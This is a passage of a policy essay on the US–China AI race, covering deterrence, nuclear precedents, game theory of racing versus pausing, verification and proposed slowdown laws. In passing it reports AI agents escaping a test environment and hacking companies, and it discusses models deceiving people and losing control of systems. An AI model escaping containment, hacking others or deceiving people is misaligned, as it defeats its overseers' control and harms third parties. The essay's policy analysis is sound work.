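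Deterrence would also be lopsided, because the United States and China have different things to lose. A state that is losing the race might welcome an exchange of attacks on AI facilities in which it "trades its rook for an opponent's queen", as Mueller puts it, citing Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Threatening to hit back at China's smaller AI sector would therefore do little to protect the American one. The United States would have to make a more severe threat, which raises the risk of escalation and may be less credible. However, the American AI industry is difficult to cripple because it is large and varied. Nuclear deterrence is less sensitive to such differences because a few warheads can do unbearable damage to a country of any size.

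### What states did about nuclear weapons

States have faced a similar choice before, when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons. The United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union before and after the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949. A year after the test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned him. Its main strategy paper of 1950, NSC-68, had already rejected the idea. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at a time of its choosing, but his administration ruled out preventive war soon afterwards. There were practical and moral arguments against it. The American stockpile was small in the late 1940s, and planners feared that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe.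 Many officials also thought that a surprise attack would be wrong.

Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, sounded out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about cooperating against it, but Khrushchev showed no interest. State Department planners concluded the next year that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the following month. Despite watching the programme for years with spy planes and satellites, American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, which they did not think it could yet produce in sufficient quantity.

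In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq could do little in reply, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the raid without punishing Israel. Historians disagree about what the raid achieved. Iraq lost the reactor, but Saddam Hussein then started a larger secret programme to enrich uranium, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands. Inspectors uncovered the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

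The closest precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. It did not start a war, but it spread to computers in other countries, and security researchers exposed it within months. Iran replaced the machines. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, so the earlier sabotage had not removed what they saw as a threat.

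These cases fit the commitment model fairly well. War with the Soviet Union would have been very damaging, Washington expected China's first bombs to change little, and Iraq and Iran could not retaliate on a scale that frightened their attackers. Such a model is easy to fit afterwards, though, because nobody can measure how leaders judged their chances in war. The cases offer much less support for MAIM. The expectation of sabotage did not persuade a great power to give up its programme in any of them. The attacks that did occur delayed the programmes, and Iraq continued in greater secrecy after the strike on Osirak.

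The comparison with AI fails in several ways. China had no nuclear weapons when Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking its nuclear programme, but China and the United States both have them now, so an attack on either would be much riskier than the raids on Iraq and Iran. A data centre also does ordinary civilian work, so its owner would lose much more by giving it up than Iraq lost when its reactor was destroyed, and could more plausibly deny having dangerous plans. However, a new nuclear state mainly gains the ability to deter others. If superintelligence allowed its owner to dominate everyone else, a rival would have a better reason to attack than Truman or Johnson had.

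### Making it safer to come second

Some RAND researchers would reduce the pressure to attack without relying on threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the Cold War, when missiles on submarines helped steady the nuclear rivalry. The missiles could ride out a surprise attack, so neither superpower could gain much by launching one. The paper proposes making the American AI industry resilient for similar reasons, which would also avoid interrupting the industry's progress.

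Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if each side's most dangerous projects remain easy to damage. As Mueller acknowledges, a country cannot maximize its protection and also reassure its rival by staying vulnerable. If the United States protected its laboratories and kept racing, China might think it was losing both the race and the means to stop it. Resilience is much less alarming if the leader also convinces others that it will not exploit its position. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell how much power AGI could give it. Trump oversold it when he said that "whoever wins AI wins."

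*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries. This would be difficult, and might need technical breakthroughs, if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and that it wanted to use it against them. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be unsure, and partial reassurance could then be enough to keep them from attacking. In its worked example, the declining state would stop preferring war if it could rely on keeping a third of the prize from next year on. That is well short of an equal share but more than the fifth it can count on without a guarantee.

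## The case for slowing down together, and whether it could be enforced

A country that is pulling ahead can promise its rival a share of the benefits, but the rival has little reason to believe it. If both countries slowed down, neither would get far enough ahead to need such a promise. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments should want a joint slowdown for selfish reasons. They accept two assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's call to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this advantage and care above all about survival. They argue that under these assumptions, a race would defeat its own purpose.

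### Why the reasons to race are also reasons not to

If a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building one. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without this danger. The rival might not understand the stakes, but those who argue for racing assume that it does. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. Or the rival might believe it could still win, in which case the race is close and neither side can count on victory.

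Losing control would also be worse than usual, because a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would threaten its owner just as much if it escaped. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, since gradual improvement would let rivals keep up or intervene. Such fast improvement would also leave the least time to check whether safety methods that worked on one generation of AI still work on the next.

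They also argue that a race to protect democracy from China could end democracy in the United States, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on superintelligence being decisive, which they don't try to prove. Someone who doubts this can ignore their conclusion, but also loses the main reason to race. Of the three points, the one about domestic power is the least reliable source of restraint, because a leader who expects to be in charge may not see that power as a drawback.

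### When cheating pays and when it doesn't

Whether two governments can agree to hold back depends on what each would gain by cheating. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
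| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| United States races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races whatever it expects China to do. China reasons the same way, so each gets 1, though each would have gotten 10 if both had held back.

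Katzke and Futerman think the contest for superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, with the same structure as Graylin's stag hunt. In their example, racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner risks war, loss of control and upheaval at home.

| Assurance game | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

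Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, but would still rather race than be the only one holding back. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth (about 11 percent). This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

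That result depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would slow down, and at 9.9 it would need to be about 91 percent sure. Above 10, no amount of trust is enough, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Which game the two countries are playing depends on how good a safe victory would be and how likely racing is to end in disaster. If a safe victory is worth 12 and a disaster is worth nothing, racing against a rival that holds back is a mistake when the chance of disaster is above about 17 percent. If a safe victory is worth 20, the threshold is 50 percent. Aschenbrenner and Tegmark could therefore agree on everything about chips and China and still disagree about which game it is.

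Even a government that fears superintelligence may decide to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own project would escape control and a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. The United States would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

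Whether states pause also depends on the size of the leader's advantage. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. Both pause if they consider a catastrophe bad enough, and both race if they fear defeat more than catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when they are almost level. Between these extremes, in some cases each will pause if it trusts the other to, and in others the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain, and so does moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

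Roussel and colleagues believe the room for a pause is limited today but growing, because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But this evidence is mostly about researchers and the American public, while the model depends on what the US and Chinese governments fear. Polls of Americans provide very little evidence about what China's leaders think.

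The heads of two leading AI developers have said that they would prefer to pause if everyone did. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would call for a pause provided that all his rivals took part. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed: "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." He added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as an example of firms that want to slow down only if their rivals do. In the paper's model, firms reach this position when the risk of disaster becomes large compared with the extra profit from better AI. Before that, each firm keeps going whatever the other does.

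This is easy to say on a stage, and neither company stopped. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could bind a state that thought its survival was at stake, so they rely on checking compliance.

### From building brakes to banning superintelligence

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed an early scheme for companies in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work. They resume once adequate precautions are in place. The scheme doesn't slow anyone down until a test finds something, so it depends heavily on the tests.

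In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked for the ability to slow down if it ever became necessary, rather than for a slowdown itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

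In September, Amodei called for the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
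2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful ones. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models in the meantime.

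On 30 November Amodei turned this into an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training or internal use as well as release. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on compute. He doesn't give values for those levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so it is hard to tell how much the law would slow companies down.

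Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) scathingly compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He assumes that AI will need six more generations of Claude to reach the levels he fears, which he considers optimistic. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the time Amodei wants. But companies could continue their research with the previous model during each wait, so the real delay would be shorter.

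The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, includes a safety-case regime in its 2026 plan. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some countries already require them for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. The burden of proof falls on the developer, who may not build a system if nobody knows how to show that it is safe. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, by contrast, a developer can continue until a system fails a test.

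MIRI has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4. Owners would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. At typical efficiency, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could not quickly exceed the training limit. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and might create openings for authoritarian abuse.

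Some politicians want a ban without waiting for a treaty. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. At Davos, Amodei had seemed to favour a pause if his competitors joined.

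### What inspectors would have to check

Chips are the easiest part to monitor because only a few factories can make advanced ones. Governments could register each chip as it leaves the factory, record every sale and send inspectors to count the chips in data centres. A timed exchange with a trusted server can also help prove where a chip is. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. A Chip Security bill, which thezvi lists among the measures Amodei supports, would require this kind of location check for exported chips.

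A register started today would miss chips that smugglers have already moved, and each government would have to trust the other to declare what its own factories make. Even a small hidden stock could matter, because 10,000 H100s running at typical efficiency could repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's in about two months. They would draw roughly 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories, so satellites could easily overlook the site.

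**Training runs** are harder to verify, because counting chips does not show what the chips are computing. Developers could declare each large run and save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy to the next, and check that the results match. If they checked 1 percent of the intervals, a developer that had falsified 300 of them would have about a 5 percent chance of escaping detection.

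Rival states have never used this method on each other. Inspectors would handle weights that the developer wants to keep secret, so both countries would need a facility they trusted. Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because a model in that stage of training spends much of its time producing answers, which looks from outside like serving customers. The method would also miss a training run on chips that the developer never declared.

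Internal models matter because a company can use its best system for research without releasing it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that when Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay, he said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That kind of slowdown would leave the research feedback loop running.

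Embedded evaluators are the main way for outsiders to see what happens inside an AI company, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to accept them. thezvi reports that the evaluators are not getting the full access they were promised, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. If friendly evaluators from the same country can't get full access, Chinese inspectors at OpenAI or American inspectors at DeepSeek would have much more trouble getting it.

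**Research** leaves the fewest traces. A small team can find a better training method with modest computing power and take it elsewhere from memory. Governments could interview scientists, watch for researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and protect and reward whistleblowers, but these measures wouldn't reliably catch a disciplined group that believed in its work. Ignoring research, however, would gradually make a limit on compute useless. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

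Katzke and Futerman propose combining satellites, auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips, so that a cheater would have to evade them all. If each of the four methods had a 50 percent chance of catching a secret project, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch about 94 percent of such projects. But the failures would often be related, because a government that kept its chips off the register would probably also keep auditors out and choose staff who wouldn't talk.

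Someone also has to act when the checks find a violation. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as quoted by Katzke and Futerman. They think such measures would seldom be necessary, because a cheater would know that exposure meant a renewed race and perhaps a war. Exposure deters cheating only if it comes early enough for the other side to catch up or intervene. Inspectors who usually found secret projects within a year would usually catch a two-year project in time, but they would be too late if AI could speed up its own research enough to finish in three months.

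### Missiles and anthrax

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that partly resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to examine what left the factory. This let them rule out the SS-20 without learning everything about the SS-25. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

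The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people. Some of those involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which is how cooperation fails in an assurance game.

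Research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which Katzke and Futerman summarise, helps explain the difference. Arms control works best when outsiders can distinguish the weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon's technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. An inspector can recognise a ballistic missile, and a country can open its missile factories to inspection without opening its whole industry. Biological weapons are harder to distinguish from civilian technology, because a fermenter that grows anthrax can also make vaccines.

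Ordinary AI is more like the fermenter, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty on all military AI would probably fail. They expect a project to build superintelligence to be more like the missile, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would depend on it yet. This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, because the companies closest to superintelligence are getting there by improving products they already sell, in data centres that also serve their customers. An inspector would have to distinguish the next version of a coding assistant from a step towards superintelligence, and the same system may be both. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become much harder if developers could train across many small sites or with far less compute.

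A treaty could make the missile comparison more accurate by requiring developers to train models and serve customers in separate data centres. That would be expensive, but inspectors could then concentrate on far fewer buildings.

### The restraint that exists

The broadest commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out for the law firm's clients:

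- They will monitor their models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and prevent them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

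The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common test.

The accord could lead to stronger measures. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could later check whether it was complying with a limit on the pace of AI development. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The administration has not moved in that direction. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep America in the lead, with a report on the risks and opportunities due in 120 days, in early February 2027.

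Individual companies have gone further, and Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Not all their rivals have followed. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The releases were consistent with Hassabis's offer at Davos to support a pause if everyone joined, but they also illustrate the problem that Amodei described there.

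### Governments that refuse, and other obstacles

Neither government has agreed to slow down. Trump rejected the idea within a day of Amodei's first essay. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel and colleagues.

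The think tank objects to stopping alone, which an agreement is meant to avoid. Amodei would also protect the American lead during a slowdown by keeping advanced chips from China and making American models harder to steal or distil, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures make sense if China is the follower in Roussel and colleagues' model, waiting to overtake a leader that pauses. But they also give Beijing a reason to see pacing as a plan to keep China in second place. An agreement would probably have to relax some of them in return for inspections. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept this, because the officials who fear China enough to want a treaty may be the least willing to send it chips.

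The American companies could slow down first, since the effects would be temporary. In his November essay, Amodei puts the best American models at most six to 12 months ahead of China's. If China kept going and each legally required wait of two to three months delayed American models by the same amount, the lead would last between two and six generations of models. Congress could end the experiment if China showed no interest in joining. Chinese developers that rely on distilling American models would also slow down somewhat.

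Secret cheating is the most serious objection, especially to agreements that would slow development the most. A hidden project with a few thousand chips is unlikely to overtake an open industry with millions, so an agreement to go more slowly can tolerate some cheating. A total ban is more fragile because the open industry would stop and a cheater could eventually pass it. Aschenbrenner's warning about a secret programme upsetting the balance therefore applies more to MIRI's treaty than to Amodei's speed limit.

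In the United States, companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, which treats a deal between competitors to restrict output much like price-fixing. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, even though the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Alaga and Schuett regard antitrust as one of the main obstacles to their scheme. A law that required every frontier company to slow down would remove the problem, and competitors are free to lobby for one together. This is one reason the companies keep turning to the government, even though it doesn't want to regulate them.

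Critics also suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says that rules written for laboratories with many lawyers would let the incumbents "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. He also objects that Amodei would give regulators a kill switch and has no plan for keeping them honest. Amodei answers the first complaint by saying that the law would exempt smaller companies. Slowing only the most advanced developers would also let others catch up, at least until they got close enough for the rules to apply. Le Pogam's worry about regulators is harder to dismiss, because an official who can block a training run for safety reasons can also block it to help a friend or punish a critic, and Anthropic has already fallen out with the Pentagon.

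Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI turns out to be as useful as its developers hope. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, or about 0.08 percent of the world's eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.08 percentage points. A 20-year ban would need to lower it by about 1.5 points. Many advocates of a slowdown think the danger is far greater than that, but the comparison depends on how much the extra time would reduce it, and a delay in which researchers learned nothing would not reduce it at all.

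## Would a lead in AI be decisive, and could it be kept?

Whether a government should race, threaten or hold back depends heavily on what a lead in AI would be worth. A lead would be decisive only if its holder could turn better AI into power over other countries and stay ahead long enough to do so. The best models might bring great power but spread within months, or a country might stay ahead for decades and gain little from it.

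### Turning better AI into power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect the balance between the United States and China. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the country that had it would still need to use it for particular valuable tasks, and more cheaply than the alternatives. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power, each of which faces obstacles.

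The first is economic growth. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that growth could reach tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leader's economy would dwarf the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that such a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. RAND's simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest a much smaller effect, with growth up to 3.8 percentage points faster in an economy that embraces AI agents. If a rival grew at 2 percent a year, that difference would roughly double the leader's size relative to the rival over 20 years. The American economy was about twice the size of China's in 2012, and the United States could not dictate to China then.

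Slow adoption could keep even this gain small. CFR doubts that the leaders in frontier models will necessarily benefit most, because a country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change matter as much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *National Power After AI* that industrialisation changed national power enormously, but in waves over decades.

AGI could also give a country influence over what people elsewhere read and believe. The main obstacle is censorship. According to CSIS's *Channeling Augustus*, China's Great Firewall and similar controls in Russia and Iran make audiences in those countries hard but not impossible to reach. A country might instead spread its values through the models it exports. Drexel worries about this because Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and cheap Chinese models are popular abroad.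 But he also notes that American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles and China turned it into an instrument of surveillance. Similarly, anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it for purposes its developers didn't intend.

In war, AGI could make decisions better and faster. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that existing military and political realities limit the value of both improvements. If an army needs two days to plan an operation and 20 days to move its troops and supplies, instant planning would shorten the whole operation by only 9 percent. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics matter too. The other side can also take countermeasures, such as dispersing its missile launchers, disconnecting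 its command systems from public networks and using slightly older AI to find its own weaknesses.

Aschenbrenner replies that AI would also remove the industrial limits, because robot factories would produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. His military argument therefore depends partly on his economic one, and on the leader having time to build the factories.

Loss of control, Stokes's fourth mechanism, could take power away from the country with the best AI. The first country to build AGI would also be the first to face this danger, although a serious accident might harm other countries too. People could limit the damage by shutting the system down, but only if they noticed the problem in time and did not depend on it too much.

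The last mechanism is political. Mass unemployment could divide the leading country. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* calls the coming disruption of work a "sizable blind spot" in American strategy, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society. Abroad, a country that seemed close to dominance might attract allies who wanted a share of the benefits, or frighten others into uniting against it.

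Scores on AI tests do not measure how well a country turns AI into power. Better evidence would be output per worker rising in countries with the newest models but not in those using year-old ones, or the side with the newer model continuing to win war games after its opponent had time to adapt.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The American nuclear monopoly is a useful historical test. It lasted from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, until the Soviet test of August 1949. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. He finds it less clear that coming second, third or fourth mattered so much in the Cold War.

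The monopoly benefited the United States, which cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million within two years while still promising to protect Western Europe. But the bomb did not force the Soviet Union to give up control of Eastern Europe or accept the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although the ones he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air until the blockade ended.

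The bomb had a limited effect partly because the United States had so few. The country had about nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, when its war planners doubted that bombing alone could stop the Soviet army. American leaders were also reluctant to use such a destructive weapon over anything less than a major war, so it was of little use in everyday bargaining. Drexel concludes that clever nuclear diplomacy did more to win the Cold War than superiority did.

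A government could use AI every day for trade, spying or research without killing anyone, which was not true of the bomb. Once a model exists, its owner can run as many copies as its chips allow, while building a few hundred bombs took years. Unlike a bomb, AI might also help design its own successors. But a leader in AI would face rivals who have nuclear weapons and only slightly older models. The nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that a superior weapon need not bring obedience, but weak evidence about a lead that strengthens itself.

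The American nuclear monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. Weeks before the first Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed American designs to Moscow, and Soviet scientists copied one of them for their first device. Historians commonly estimate that this saved the Soviets one or two years.

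### How far behind the followers are

No country has led in AI by anything close to four years. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind closed ones on average. That gap is eight points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

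Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7 percent, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Yet in late 2026 the best Chinese model was 18 points behind the best American one on the Artificial Analysis index. A small difference in score can represent months of work, especially on tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

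Even the size of the gap in months depends on how it is measured. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as companies release models, so a follower's score rarely matches one of the leader's exactly. Suppose a Chinese model scores 50 in September, and the American frontier stood at 48 in January and 54 in May. The gap is eight months counting from January and four counting from May. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a little under seven. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trends to both countries' results.

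All these figures compare publicly available models. If American laboratories wait longer than Chinese ones to release their strongest models, the true gap is larger. Independent evaluators could measure the gap by giving unpublished tasks to the best internal models in both countries every few months, but neither government allows its rival's evaluators such access.

### How followers catch up

Followers learn much from what leaders publish, and simply knowing that something works saves them from exploring dead ends. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of its methods secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and published its training method.

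Companies can also hire people who know what their rivals tried. Even a researcher who takes no files remembers which experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't have to repeat them. This knowledge is hard to contain because people in the industry change jobs often.

Distillation lets a follower train its own model on the answers of a leader's model without knowing how the leader built it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation costs much less than original research, but it works only on models the follower can query. A leader can make distillation harder by hiding a model's reasoning, blocking suspicious accounts or delaying the model's release.

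Theft can remove a lead much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which a thief could copy in less than a day over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second connection. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would fall behind again without the ability to continue the research. Stealing methods is slower, but the benefit lasts longer. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets while he was working with Chinese firms. The secrets included designs for Google's computing systems.

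### Whether chip controls slowed China

Since these routes are difficult to close, the United States has concentrated on chips. Its policy has changed direction several times:

- **October 2022.** The Biden administration restricted exports to China of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips, the A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the rules. They passed data to other chips more slowly but lost little computing power.
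- **October 2023.** Washington closed this gap by changing the limits. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less computing power but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them.
- **December 2024.** New rules restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.
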